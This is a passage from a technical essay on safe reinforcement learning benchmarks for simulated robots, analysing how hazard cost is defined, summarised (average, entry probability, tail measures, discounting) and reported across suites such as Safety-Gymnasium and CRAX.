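On the way to one goal, the differences in this first term add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever route the robot takes. A detour around a hazard therefore loses no progress reward, but it takes time, and because the episode has a fixed length, a slower robot reaches fewer goals. In the pair of CRAX episodes described earlier, the agent that ignored cost needed about 30 steps per goal and the constrained one about 32. This gap is small, but it would be larger in an arena where hazards forced longer detours.

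The simulator returns the cost in a separate record of additional information about the step. Unconstrained algorithms can ignore this record and train as if the hazards did not exist, so researchers can run them and constrained algorithms in the same environment. The record lists a cost for each kind of object and a combined cost. In the benchmark, simultaneous violations do not add up in the combined cost, so touching a vase while standing in a hazard at Level 2 still gives a combined cost of 1.

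In this example, each step the robot spends in the hazard adds a cost of 1, and the episode continues whether the robot drives out or stays. The total cost over the episode therefore measures time spent in danger, but not how often the robot entered. A total of 25 might come from 25 one-step entries or from one stay of 25 steps. Counting steps also favors speed, since a robot that crosses a hazard twice as fast incurs half the cost. That is sensible for a patch of radiation, where harm depends on the length of exposure, but not for a pit, where a single entry does the harm.

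Ending the episode at the first unsafe step would make the average cost equal the probability of entering an unsafe region, as on the lava boards. It would also cut short the measurement of task performance and prevent the agent from learning how to leave one. CRAX instead ends an episode when a walking robot falls, which also stops hazard cost from accumulating. A robot that falls early can therefore have a low cost, so cost needs to be read alongside return and episode length.

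### What the sensors leave out

Pseudo-lidar solves much of the perception problem before the agent starts. Each ring responds to only one kind of object, so the robot never has to work out whether the thing in front of it is a vase or a goal. Because the program loops over the objects instead of tracing rays through the scene, a pillar doesn't hide the hazard behind it. Safety Gym also offers ray-traced lidar, but pseudo-lidar is the default. With it, the benchmark measures how well a robot avoids dangers that it has already identified. Mistakes in identifying them do not enter the score. (Agents that learn from camera images in CRAX do worse on both reward and cost.)

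In other respects the robot observes too little. Lidar gives the positions of other objects, but none of the sensors that Ray and colleagues list measures their velocities. The baseline policies were feedforward networks, which act only on the current observation. Such a policy can respond to a gremlin close on the left, but not to whether it is approaching or moving away. Some of the cost in the Button tasks, which include gremlins, may therefore come from the limited observations rather than the learning algorithm. A simple test would be to give the agent a memory or several successive observations at once.

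### Safety-Gymnasium and its relatives

Safety Gym connected to MuJoCo through software that received no updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite to work with MuJoCo directly. It kept the three robots and three tasks, and adjusted Point and Car to reduce their excessive oscillations. It also added two robots, a racing car and a four-legged Ant, and three tasks called Run, Circle and Velocity. In Velocity, the robot earns reward for moving forward but must stay below a speed limit, so safety depends on its speed rather than its location. The new suite also includes tasks in which several agents control parts of one body, and more realistic scenes for agents that learn from images.

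Ji and colleagues noticed that constrained algorithms performed much alike on the Velocity tasks but differed widely on the navigation tasks. They link this to the high randomness of the navigation tasks. In their results table, which covers eight constrained algorithms, average cost exceeded the limit in 4 of 48 combinations of algorithm and task on the Velocity tasks and in 87 of 160 on the navigation tasks. However, they write in the text that none exceeded it on the Velocity tasks.

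Random layouts can't be the whole explanation, though. The worst navigation task was Circle, with 32 of 40 results over the limit, compared with 27 for Button, 15 for Goal and 13 for Push. In Circle, the robot earns reward by moving along a circle that extends beyond a boundary, and the danger is crossing that boundary rather than hitting scattered hazards. The best safe path runs along the boundary for part of the way, so even a small steering error there can take the robot across. In Goal, the robot can often stay well away from hazards and lose little reward. How close the rewarded path comes to the danger may matter as much as whether the layout changes.

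Gronauer (2022) built *Bullet-Safety-Gym* on a free physics engine because MuJoCo was then proprietary. The suite combines four robots (Ball, Car, Drone and Ant) with four tasks and shuffles the layout between episodes. Its Reach task resembles Goal but mixes solid obstacles with ones the robot can pass through. The robots detect obstacles with simulated laser rays.

In Gather, another of Gronauer's tasks, the robot collects apples and avoids bombs. Cost arises only when it touches a bomb, so the total is closer to a count of accidents than to a measure of time in danger. The cost limit is 0.2 per episode, compared with 10 or 25 in the other tasks. Comparing these limits requires knowing what one unit of cost stands for in each task. If each bomb adds 1, a limit of 0.2 would allow one accident in five episodes. Episode length also varies by robot, from 250 to 1,000 steps. In a Run task with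 the Ball robot, a limit of 25 allows unsafe behaviour on a tenth of the steps.

*GUARD*, by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), extends Safety Gym mainly by adding more kinds of robots and hazards. It sorts hazards by whether a robot can pass through them, whether they move, and whether they lie on the ground or float above it. The most interesting addition is the ghost, an unsafe circle that moves slowly towards the robot. A robot that starts outside stationary hazards can stay safe by doing nothing, but a ghost can reach a robot that stays still, so a low cost requires some skill at avoidance.

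Zhao and colleagues replaced eight stationary hazards with eight ghosts under the same cost rule. The cost of TRPO, which ignores safety, rose for every robot they tried. They also report that most of the constrained algorithms became safer with ghosts, measuring safety as each algorithm's cost divided by TRPO's. Because TRPO's cost had risen, an algorithm could improve on this measure while spending more time in danger than before. The ratio shows how much safer an algorithm is than an agent that ignores cost in the same environment, but it is not evidence that ghosts lead to safer behaviour.

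Safety-Gymnasium remains the common reference. Tomilin and colleagues (June 2026) call it the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous control, and compare their own benchmark with it. Some current work trains agents on recorded data instead of in a simulator. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses DSRL, a collection of datasets for safe reinforcement learning. Any unsafe steps are already in the data, so training causes no new ones.

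### What CRAX changed

CRAX runs the simulation on a graphics processor instead of ordinary processors, which lets it run thousands of copies of an environment at once. Tomilin and colleagues compared its speed with Safety-Gymnasium's on the same machine, using one Goal task and two Velocity tasks. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few copies. As they added copies, its speed levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, and beyond 256 copies the machine ran out of memory. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second on the task with a humanoid robot and about a million on the other two. These peaks are 25 to 180 times those of Safety-Gymnasium.

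They ran all their experiments in two weeks on one graphics processor and estimate that the same experiments would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, fifty times as many as Point and Car had in the original Safety Gym experiments. Simulating that many steps would take about seven hours at 20,000 steps per second and a little over eight minutes at a million, not counting the time for learning.

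With that much training available, Tomilin and colleagues made the navigation tasks harder. Goal now takes place in a walled arena with more goals and denser hazards of mixed shapes and sizes. In the two harder levels of Push, the goal moves. Scores on these tasks therefore can't be compared with scores from Safety-Gymnasium, even where the tasks have the same names.

To check that CRAX reproduces the older Safety-Gymnasium where it should, the CRAX paper trains PPO-Lagrangian in both suites on the Ant's Velocity task. In both, the return settled near 3,000 and the cost oscillated around the limit of 25. Reaching that return took about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. Some gap is expected because the suites differ in how they simulate contact and in details of the learning algorithm. The similar results are reassuring about the physics, but the Velocity task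 imposes a speed limit and has no hazards or lidar, so it doesn't test the redesigned navigation tasks.

### Obstacles that push back

The easiest level of CRAX's Goal task has 12 hazards, all of which the robot can drive through. The middle level has 8 of these hazards and 8 solid obstacles, and the hardest has 12 hazards and 8 solid obstacles. Only the cost signal gives the robot a reason to steer around a hazard it can cross. But even an agent that learns from reward alone will tend to avoid solid obstacles, because they block the way and driving into them wastes time.

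At the easiest level, the expected trade-off between return and cost is small. PPO had a return of 36.6 and a cost of 100.4. PPO-Lagrangian's return was about 6 per cent lower, at 34.3, and its cost was about three quarters lower, at 24.9.

The results are very different at the middle level, where obstacles are solid. PPO had a return of 30.0 and a cost of 97.3. FOCOPS, a constrained algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, was safer and had more than twice the return, with a return of 73.3 and a cost of 24.6. However, safety and return did not always improve together. PPOSauté, which adds the remaining cost budget to what the agent observes, also had about twice PPO's return, at 61.3, but its cost was higher than PPO's, at 126.9.

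More likely, PPO learned the task badly with the settings used. One such setting caps how far PPO may change an action's probability. Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering this cap from 0.3 to 0.1 on the Push task raised the returns of three constrained algorithms based on PPO from between 25 and 34 to about 81. PPO's return at CRAX's middle level is therefore a poor reference point for what an agent can earn when it ignores safety.

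Solid objects raise another measurement problem because each step of contact adds the same cost, however hard the robot hits. A robot that leans gently on a pillar for ten steps accumulates ten times the cost of one that strikes it at full speed and bounces off on the next step, although for a real robot the full-speed collision is usually worse. A cost based on impact force would capture the difference, and it seems feasible because the simulator already has to calculate contacts.

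### Cost that grows with depth

CRAX also changes what it costs to be inside some hazards. For a round hazard with radius r, a robot at distance d from the centre pays an amount proportional to

max(0, 1 − d/r)

on each step. The cost is zero at the edge and largest at the centre. Square hazards and contact with solid obstacles still have an indicator cost, meaning one fixed amount whenever the condition holds. CRAX adds up the costs of all the hazards involved, whereas Safety Gym's combined cost never exceeds 1 per step.

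An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a robot at constant speed needs 20 steps to cross a hazard through its centre. If it passes nearer the edge, never closer to the centre than four fifths of the radius, it is inside for 12 steps. With a weight of 1, the costs are:

| Path | Steps inside | Indicator cost | Graded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the centre | 20 | 20 | about 10 |
| Near the edge | 12 | 12 | about 1.6 |

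The path near the edge incurs a little over half the cost of the path through the centre under the indicator rule, and about one sixth under the graded rule. A limit of 25 allows two passes near the edge per episode under the indicator rule and around sixteen under the graded rule. An agent that satisfies the limit under the graded rule may therefore enter hazards much more often than one that satisfies the same limit under the indicator rule.

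Which rule is better depends on the danger. Grading makes sense where harm increases towards the middle, as with heat from a fire. It also lowers the cost as a learning agent moves outwards, so the agent gets useful feedback even before it has left the hazard. However, a graded cost no longer directly measures time in the hazard. An indicator cost of 10 in Safety Gym means ten unsafe steps, but a graded cost of 10 could come from any number of steps above ten. A cost of zero means nearly the same thing under both rules, that the robot stayed out of the hazard. Neither rule registers a near miss, so a robot that passes a millimetre outside the hazard gets the same cost as one that stays on the other side of the arena.

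### Can the robot avoid all cost?

If the generator places a robot where it cannot avoid entering a hazard, some of its cost is due to the layout and not to the policy. Keswani and colleagues call a state feasible if some policy could satisfy the safety constraint at every step from there on, and infeasible if every policy eventually violates it. Infeasible states can lie well outside the hazard. A car heading for a hazard too fast to brake or turn away is already in an infeasible state, although it has incurred no cost yet. The five-obstacle plane has no such states outside its obstacles, because the agent has no momentum and can choose a new velocity at every step. The obstacles' positions also leave a clear route between them.

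In the larger suites, the lowest average cost achieved by any agent is an upper bound on the average cost that is unavoidable. Ji and colleagues report costs as multiples of the limit, and for Doggo in the easier Goal task, three of the eight constrained algorithms have a cost of 0.00. With a limit of 25 and results rounded to two decimals, that means an average of less than about an eighth of an unsafe step per episode. In CRAX, PPOSauté had an average cost of 0.2 on the easiest Goal level with one unusually cautious setting. Robots in these two environments therefore seldom start in positions that make much cost unavoidable.

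However, these agents barely did their tasks. Two of the three Doggo agents had a return of 0.00 on a scale where PPO's return is 1, and the cautious CRAX agent had a return of −0.6. They show that a robot can be safe if it makes no progress. It is harder to tell whether a robot can also reach goal after goal at zero cost, particularly at the dense levels, where a goal may appear in a gap between hazards. The more successful agents in the same results don't settle this, because most of them trained with a cost limit of 25 and had no incentive to reduce their cost further once they were below it.

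GUARD comes closer to a test, because Zhao and colleagues set the target cost to zero for all the constrained algorithms. The end-to-end algorithms, including CPO and the Lagrangian methods, had difficulty eliminating violations. This could be a weakness of the algorithms, or some of the cost could be unavoidable, especially with ghosts closing in on the robot. A planner with complete knowledge of the layout and the robot's dynamics could help distinguish these explanations. If it found a path to the goals with no cost, the remaining violations would come from the algorithms. If it found none, the cost might still be avoidable, unless the planner could also show that no such path exists.

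## Measures of safety for a trained policy

A trained agent's cost varies between episodes, even when the layout allows the robot to avoid every hazard. The layout changes, the policy may pick actions at random, and a small difference early in an episode can determine whether the robot enters a hazard. The episodic cost C therefore has a distribution. It might be zero in most episodes, a few steps in some, and several hundred in one where the robot gets stuck. Benchmarks reduce this distribution to a single number, and agents with the same value for one such number can differ widely on another.

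### Five summaries of the same episodes

The usual summary is the average episodic cost, E[C]. Tomilin and colleagues estimate it from 128 test episodes and call a policy safe if the result is below 25. The average does not show how the unsafe steps are distributed over the episodes.

When the cost of each step is 0 or 1, the entry probability is the chance that C is at least 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls a limit on this probability a joint chance constraint, because the agent has to be safe at all steps jointly. Steps after the first unsafe one do not affect the entry probability, so an agent that remembered entering a hazard would have no reason, on this measure alone, to leave it. The entry probability also grows with episode length. A constant risk of 0.01 per cent per step gives 2.5 per cent over 250 steps and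 9.5 per cent over 1,000, so figures from suites with different episode lengths are not directly comparable.

Researchers can also measure the share of episodes in which C exceeds the limit d. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery is empty. The cost is the energy used on a trip, and the limit is the battery's charge. Even if the car's average consumption is within the limit, it can still run out on a particular trip. An agent that satisfies a limit on average can exceed it in most episodes. For example, if the limit is 25 and the cost is 26 in 96 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest, the average is just under the limit. The share does not reflect how far the cost exceeds the limit. That suits the battery example, since the car is stranded either way, but in a hazard arena it treats a cost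 of 26 the same as a cost of 900.

A tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes. It reflects how often bad episodes happen and how bad they are, but not how the cost is spread over the remaining episodes. The evaluator has to choose the percentage, and at 5 per cent a test of 128 episodes leaves only about six to average.

The last summary is the largest cost in any test episode. It doesn't measure how often high costs occur, and it never falls as researchers run more episodes, so a maximum over 1,000 episodes is not comparable with a maximum over 50. The matching constraint is that C stays within d with probability 1, which Wachi and colleagues call an almost sure constraint. They show that an agent meets it if and only if no step ever costs more than the remaining budget. PPOSauté uses this idea by letting the agent observe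 its remaining budget.

Three hypothetical agents show how much the choice of safety measure matters. Each runs for 1,000 steps per episode and averages a cost of 25 per episode. The grazing agent spends 25 steps in a hazard in every episode. The mixed agent has no cost in half of its episodes, a cost of 20 in 40 per cent and a cost of 170 in 10 per cent. The stuck agent has no cost in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends all of the remaining episode in a hazard.

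| Agent | Average cost | Entry probability | Share above 25 | Average of worst 5% | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grazing | 25 | 100% | 0% | 25 | 25 |
| Mixed | 25 | 50% | 10% | 170 | 170 |
| Stuck | 25 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 500 | 1,000 |

A benchmark that compares average cost with a limit of 25 passes all three agents. If the hazard is a pit, the stuck agent is the safest, because it falls in once in 40 episodes, while the others fall in during at least half of their episodes. If the hazard is a patch of mild radiation that does harm only after a long stay, the grazing agent is the safest. The cost signal is the same in both cases, so choosing the right measure requires knowledge of the hazard.

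### What an average cost implies about entry

For costs of 0 or 1 per step, average cost and entry probability constrain each other. Take an episode of N steps, and let I be 1 if the agent enters an unsafe region and 0 if it does not. Without an entry, C is 0. With one, C is at least 1 and at most N. In either case

I ≤ C ≤ N · I

Averaging over episodes turns I into the entry probability, so P(entry) ≤ E[C] ≤ N · P(entry), or

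E[C]/N ≤ P(entry) ≤ E[C]

Wachi and colleagues prove the right-hand part another way, using Boole's inequality. By this inequality, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Here the events are "unsafe at step 1", "unsafe at step 2" and so on, and their chances add up to the average cost.

With N = 1,000 and an average cost of 25, the left-hand side is 2.5 per cent. The right-hand side is 25, which doesn't restrict a probability, so the entry probability can be anywhere from 2.5 to 100 per cent. The stuck and grazing agents are at the two ends of this range. A reader who sees an average cost of 25 in a results table therefore learns almost nothing about how often the agent entered a hazard.

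The right-hand part becomes useful when the average is small. If a designer wants the agent to enter a hazard in at most 5 per cent of episodes and can control only the average cost, a limit of 0.05 guarantees this. No higher limit does, because an agent that takes exactly one unsafe step in each unsafe episode enters a hazard with probability equal to its average cost. A limit of 0.05 is 500 times stricter than a limit of 25.

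Setting the limit on average cost equal to the acceptable probability of entry is stricter than necessary for most agents. Average cost is the probability of entry multiplied by the average cost of the episodes that contain an entry. If a robot typically takes 20 steps to cross a hazard, at a cost of 1 per step, it must enter in no more than one episode in 400 to meet a limit of 0.05, even though the designer would have accepted one in 20. If a paper reports the average cost of the unsafe episodes alongside the overall average, readers can divide the overall average by it to get the probability of entry.

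None of this applies to the graded hazards in CRAX, where the cost falls to zero at the edge. The upper bound fails there because an entry no longer has to incur a cost of at least 1. A robot could move just inside a hazard in every episode and still have an average cost of 0.05.

### Limiting the entry probability itself

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much return a designer gives up by controlling entry through average cost. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) had already established the proposition they start from, which is another form of the upper bound above. If the share of steps on which the agent is safe is on average at least 1 − δ/N, the agent stays safe for a whole episode of N steps with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 5 per cent and 1,000 steps,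 that share is 99.995 per cent.

The reverse does not hold, so three constraints of increasing leniency fit inside one another:

- average cost at most δ
- entry probability at most δ
- average cost at most δN

Any policy that satisfies one of these also satisfies those below it. The best return under the entry constraint therefore lies between the best returns under the two cost constraints. Call the best return under the strict cost limit R_strict and the best return under the entry constraint R_entry. The theorem of Chen and colleagues, rewritten in terms of episodic cost, is

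R_strict ≤ R_entry ≤ R_strict + λ · δ · (N − 1)

λ is roughly how much more return the best agent could achieve if the strict limit allowed one more unsafe step per episode. If λ = 0.1, δ = 5 per cent and N = 1,000, the two best returns differ by at most about 5. When λ is small, it hardly matters which constraint the designer uses. At δ = 0 the constraints coincide, since an average cost of zero already rules out every entry.

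For the upper bound, Chen and colleagues assume that the policy class, the set of policies that the agent's network or formula can represent, contains every possible way of choosing actions in each state. Each further relaxation of the cost limit then gains at most as much return as the one before, so λ, the gain at the strict limit, caps the total gain. With a restricted class, the upper bound can fail because a slightly looser limit may admit a much better policy. Large neural networks can approximate any policy closely, and for them the theorem holds with an added error that shrinks as the network grows. The lower bound does not need this assumption because it follows from the nesting alone.

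The lower bound is less useful as a guide to practice than it looks, because it compares the entry constraint with a cost limit strict enough to guarantee the same entry probability. A researcher could instead train agents under several looser cost limits, measure how often each agent enters a hazard, and keep the agent with the highest return among those that enter in at most 5 per cent of test episodes.

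The experiments follow this procedure more closely. Chen and colleagues used a 10 × 10 plane with five obstacles, like the one in their 2022 paper, but started each test episode at a random safe position. They trained one set of agents with a penalty for the share of steps inside an obstacle, and another with a bonus for the probability of a fully safe episode. They varied the weight on the penalty or bonus to produce agents with different levels of safety in each set, then measured each agent's return and share of fully safe episodes over 500 test episodes. In both sets, return fell as safety rose. At equal safety, the agents trained with the bonus had the higher return overall.

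One likely reason is that an agent can reduce the per-step penalty by leaving an obstacle quickly or crossing near its edge, and neither makes the episode count as safe. The agents trained on the probability benefited only from staying out of obstacles entirely.

A second task tested a weaker policy class. The plane held a single obstacle of radius 2 in the middle, and the policy had 16 adjustable numbers, which defined one steering rule for open ground and another for the area near the obstacle. The agents trained on the probability again had the better trade-off. In the five-obstacle task, which used a flexible policy, the gap that the theorem allows had shrunk as agents became safer, but here it did not visibly shrink. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the weaker policy's poorer steering, which means it must give up more performance to be safe.

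They also addressed a weakness of their 2022 method, in which the agent learned nothing about safety from an episode with any unsafe step. The new version replaces the outcome of the rest of the episode with an estimated chance of staying safe from the next step onwards, based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. On the five-obstacle plane, it reached the target of 95 per cent safe episodes faster and with less variation between runs.

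The advantage also appeared in a lunar lander simulation, where the lander has to avoid an unsafe region of speeds by staying below 0.9 throughout its descent. The target was for 95 per cent of landings to be safe. Over ten training runs with 200 test landings each, an agent trained without a constraint was safe in 84.3 per cent of landings, one with a cumulative constraint in 89.0 per cent, and the two versions of the new method in 93.3 and 95.3 per cent. A policy that met the cost limit in the proposition would have reached the target by definition, so the agent with the cumulative constraint either was trained with a looser limit or failed to meet the limit it was given.

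The results on Safety Gym are harder to read:

| Training method | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 safety | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.79 | 80.59% | 17.65 | 79.88% |
| Cumulative constraint | 5.63 | 89.39% | 7.85 | 89.38% |
| Probabilistic constraint | 6.76 | 94.30% | 14.62 | 99.06% |

The probabilistic agent beats the cumulative one on both measures in both environments, but the two use different underlying learning algorithms, so the constraint may not be the cause. It is also unclear what the safety figures measure. Ten policies were evaluated five times each, and if each evaluation were one episode, the share of safe episodes would be an even whole-number percentage, not 94.30 or 99.06. Either each evaluation covers several episodes or the figure measures something else, such as the share of safe steps. For the unconstrained agent on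 CarGoal1, the standard deviation between runs is 39.94, exactly half the mean. Eight runs near 100 per cent and two at zero would produce these numbers, in which case none of the ten policies would be close to the average of 80.

The navigation plane therefore provides the better evidence that training on the entry probability helps when that probability is the measure that matters. But it is a small problem with 20-step episodes, and results may be less favourable with longer ones. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) tried to constrain the probability directly for humanoid robots and a small drone, and found that this tended to stall learning. They suspect the signal is too sparse, since each episode yields a single yes or no.

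They trained with a cumulative cost instead and reported the share of episodes with at least one violation. In the drone task, the drone flies to a target that moves every five seconds, while some obstacles drift at random and others come straight at it. Their method kept the share of unsafe episodes low and achieved about as much return as PPO. PPO was less safe even though its reward included penalties for danger, and raising those penalties made its training unstable. Training on one measure and testing on another is a reasonable compromise if the paper reports the measure that matters for the danger at hand.

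### Discounted and undiscounted cost

Many algorithms and theorems use the discounted sum of costs, with weights γ^t, instead of the plain sum. The same policy then has two average costs, and they can be far apart. Suppose an agent is unsafe on one step in 40, at a steady rate, so that its expected cost is 0.025 per step. Over 1,000 steps this adds up to 25. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is

0.025 · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) ≈ 0.025 / 0.01 = 2.5

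A limit of 25 is therefore much looser for the discounted sum than for the undiscounted one, because it would allow the agent to be unsafe on a quarter of all steps, or 250 per episode.

No fixed conversion factor exists, because the discounted sum depends on timing. Spending 25 steps in a hazard would do the same damage to a real robot at the start or end of an episode, but the discounted cost is about 22 for the first 25 steps and about 0.001 for the last 25.

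Discounting costs by a factor of 0.99 per step is equivalent to assuming that the episode has a 1 per cent chance of ending after every step. The chance that it is still running after t steps is 0.99^t, so the expected plain sum of costs equals the discounted sum. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* uses this equivalence to treat the two kinds of sum together. A discount factor of 0.99 suits a robot that operates for about 100 steps on average and might stop at any moment. Most benchmark episodes run for a fixed 1,000 steps, and with this discount factor the last 500 together carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight.

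Papers can use discounted cost in the theory and undiscounted cost in the results. Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint in CRAX on discounted cost and require it to hold from every starting state. In their experiments, they average the undiscounted cost over test episodes with varied starting states and compare that average with a limit of 25. Undiscounted cost is the better choice for a benchmark, since a reader can interpret it as a number of unsafe steps. But because the test uses an average, an agent that passes may still exceed the limit from some starting states, which the formal definition doesn't allow. A common implementation of PPO-Lagrangian avoids part of the mismatch, because it adjusts the penalty weight using the undiscounted cost of completed episodes.

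Discounting also weakens the step from average cost to entry probability. Mestres and colleagues work out by how much. Suppose the discounted cost meets a limit that, without discounting, would guarantee an entry probability of at most δ. With discounting, the guarantee is only

P(entry) ≤ δ · κ, where κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾) / N

The factor κ is 1 without discounting and grows with the length of the episode, because a late entry adds almost nothing to the discounted cost. For δ = 5 per cent, the guarantees are as follows:

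| Steps per episode | γ | κ | Guaranteed entry probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.10 | at most 5.5% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.71 | at most 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.72 | at most 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | about 2,300 | none |

Each drone episode lasts 1,000 steps (ten seconds at 100 decisions per second). At that length, whether the theorem guarantees anything depends on the discount factor. A designer can restore the guarantee by dividing the allowed cost by κ, but at κ = 2,300 that leaves almost none. Mestres and colleagues discount anyway because it made learning work better in practice, and they acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they measured. The measured share of unsafe episodes is therefore better evidence of how safe the trained policies are.

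### What the tails look like in practice

Most papers on these benchmarks report only averages, so it is hard to tell whether real agents resemble the grazing agent or the stuck one. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures, including the violation rate (the share of episodes with a cost above d) and the catastrophe rate (the share with a cost above 4d). With d = 25, a catastrophe is an episode with a cost above 100.

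One of their environments is the Reach task from Bullet-Safety-Gym, in which a car drives to a goal among eight puddles and a moving box. They trained PPO-Lagrangian six times and ran each policy for 200 test episodes of 500 steps. The average cost per episode was 36.1, well over the limit of 25. Yet only 20.8 per cent of the 1,200 episodes exceeded it, and 13.2 per cent had costs above 100, four times the limit.

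The 79.2 per cent of episodes within the limit have a cost of at most 25 each, so they contribute at most 19.8 to the average of 36.1. The other 20.8 per cent must contribute at least 16.3, so their average cost is at least 78. This car is more like the stuck agent than the grazing one. A designer who wanted to improve it should probably look at the worst eighth of episodes, since removing a few unsafe steps from the typical episode would achieve little.

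An agent can also pass a benchmark based on average cost despite having such a tail. In another environment, a racing car follows a walled track with 200 barriers. A version of PPO-Lagrangian with extra feedback from an image model had an average cost of 22.6, within the limit of 25, but 16.0 per cent of its episodes exceeded the limit and 7.3 per cent had costs above 100. CPO had a much higher average cost, 38.9, but a slightly lower violation rate, 14.0 per cent. The two measures can therefore rank agents differently, although the violation rates here differ by only three episodes out of 150 per agent, which does not establish that CPO violates the limit less often.

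Neither car did its task well. None of the policies that Tetteh and Fleming tested on the track completed any of its seven stages. Across the six methods, average cost rose with the distance covered towards the goal, with a correlation of 0.99, although two methods that drove much further than the rest account for much of this. A car that does not move scores well on all five summaries of cost.

The problem also affects Tetteh and Fleming's main positive result. On the hardest setting of MetaDrive, a driving simulator, feedback from the image model lowered the catastrophe rate from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent, but it also raised the share of episodes with no cost and hardly any return from 5.2 to 28.6 per cent. They point out that some of the improvement may come from cars that barely drove.

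The word "catastrophe" overstates what the rate measures. In an environment that gives a penalty of 1 for each unsafe step, 101 steps in a puddle count as a catastrophe, but a brief collision at full speed does not.

How a policy picks its actions during testing also matters. During training, the policy samples its actions at random to explore, but Tetteh and Fleming switched this randomness off for their tests. After two million steps on the Reach task, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 43.0 in the last round of training and 34.2 in the tests. The randomness may not explain the whole gap, because the two figures come from different episodes. Still, a paper that reports the cost of a final policy should state whether the policy sampled its actions at random.

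### Training against the tail

If the tail contains most of the cost, an algorithm could constrain the tail directly. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) constrains a quantile of the episodic cost instead of its average. The 95 per cent quantile is the smallest cost that at least 95 per cent of episodes do not exceed, so requiring it to be at most 25 is the same as requiring that at most 5 per cent of episodes exceed 25. In finance this quantile is called the value at risk, and the tail average described earlier is the average of the costs beyond it.

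High quantiles are difficult to estimate during training because few episodes reach them. Gao and colleagues use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, large events such as floods and market crashes. For many distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This has a scale parameter σ and a shape parameter ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. The algorithm uses the average cost as its threshold, fits σ and ξ to the episodes whose costs exceed it, and calculates the quantile from the fitted distribution.

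Suppose that the average cost is 10, that 40 per cent of episodes exceed it, and that the fit gives σ = 8 and ξ = 0.2. The worst 5 per cent of all episodes are the worst eighth of those above the threshold. The 95 per cent quantile is then

10 + (8/0.2) · ((1/8)^(−0.2) − 1) ≈ 10 + 20.6 = 30.6

This agent is far below a limit of 25 on average but exceeds it on the quantile, so the algorithm would push it to become safer. An algorithm that used only the average would not push it to change.

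An earlier method, WCSAC, constrains the tail average and assumes that costs follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues found that the Pareto curve generally fitted the tail of costs from several environments better than the bell curve did. They note that it can fit poorly where extreme and ordinary costs differ little. They also use the average as their threshold, which a large share of episodes can exceed, although the theory is about high thresholds. Their fits use as few as 20 samples, so the estimate of a rare cost depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

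In their experiments on Safety-Gymnasium, with six seeds and ten million steps per run, they report that the method quickly reached the safe range and then had zero constraint violations for the rest of training. The curves show average cost against a limit of 25, so "zero violations" means that the average stayed below the limit. The accompanying theorem guarantees the same for the expected cost. A second theorem bounds the probability of exceeding the limit below that of methods that constrain the average. A low average cost is good evidence that the added caution works, but it cannot confirm that few episodes exceed 25. Reporting the share of test episodes above 25 would test that directly, and it requires no further simulation because every test episode already produces a total cost.

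## Measures of safety during training

A trained policy can be safe even if the agent did a lot of damage while learning it, as with the two agents that kept stepping into the water in island navigation. If all the learning happens in a simulator, only the final policy's average episodic cost matters. If a real robot does the learning, every intermediate policy matters too, because even a policy that runs for a single episode can wreck the robot.

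### Cost rate

Ray and colleagues measure safety during training by the cost rate ρ, the total cost of training divided by the number of training steps. When each unsafe step costs 1, ρ is the share of training steps that were unsafe. The average cost per training episode was within a limit d if ρ · T ≤ d, where T is the average episode length in steps. For a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the highest acceptable rate is 25/1,000 = 0.025.

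Ray and colleagues call their choice of cost rate "potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. The same is true of total cost, but total cost cannot be compared between runs of different lengths. They also want the measure to cover everything the agent did in training, not just separate test episodes. Finally, they prefer to count all costs, including those below the limit, because equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. This last reason fits poorly with their view that a safety requirement has a saturation point. If the limit marks such a point, and two agents under it have costs of 5 and 20 per episode, the first is no safer than the second, even though its cost rate is four times lower.

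They acknowledge two weaknesses of the cost rate. A run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a run with a steady cost, although the unstable run is clearly worse. A much longer run can also average away harm done early. Suppose an agent spends a tenth of its first million steps in hazards and never enters one again. Its cost rate falls from 0.1 after one million steps to 0.025 after four million and 0.01 after ten million, but the total stays at 100,000 unsafe steps. For a physical robot, the total cost is therefore worth reporting next to the rate.

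### Counting only the excess

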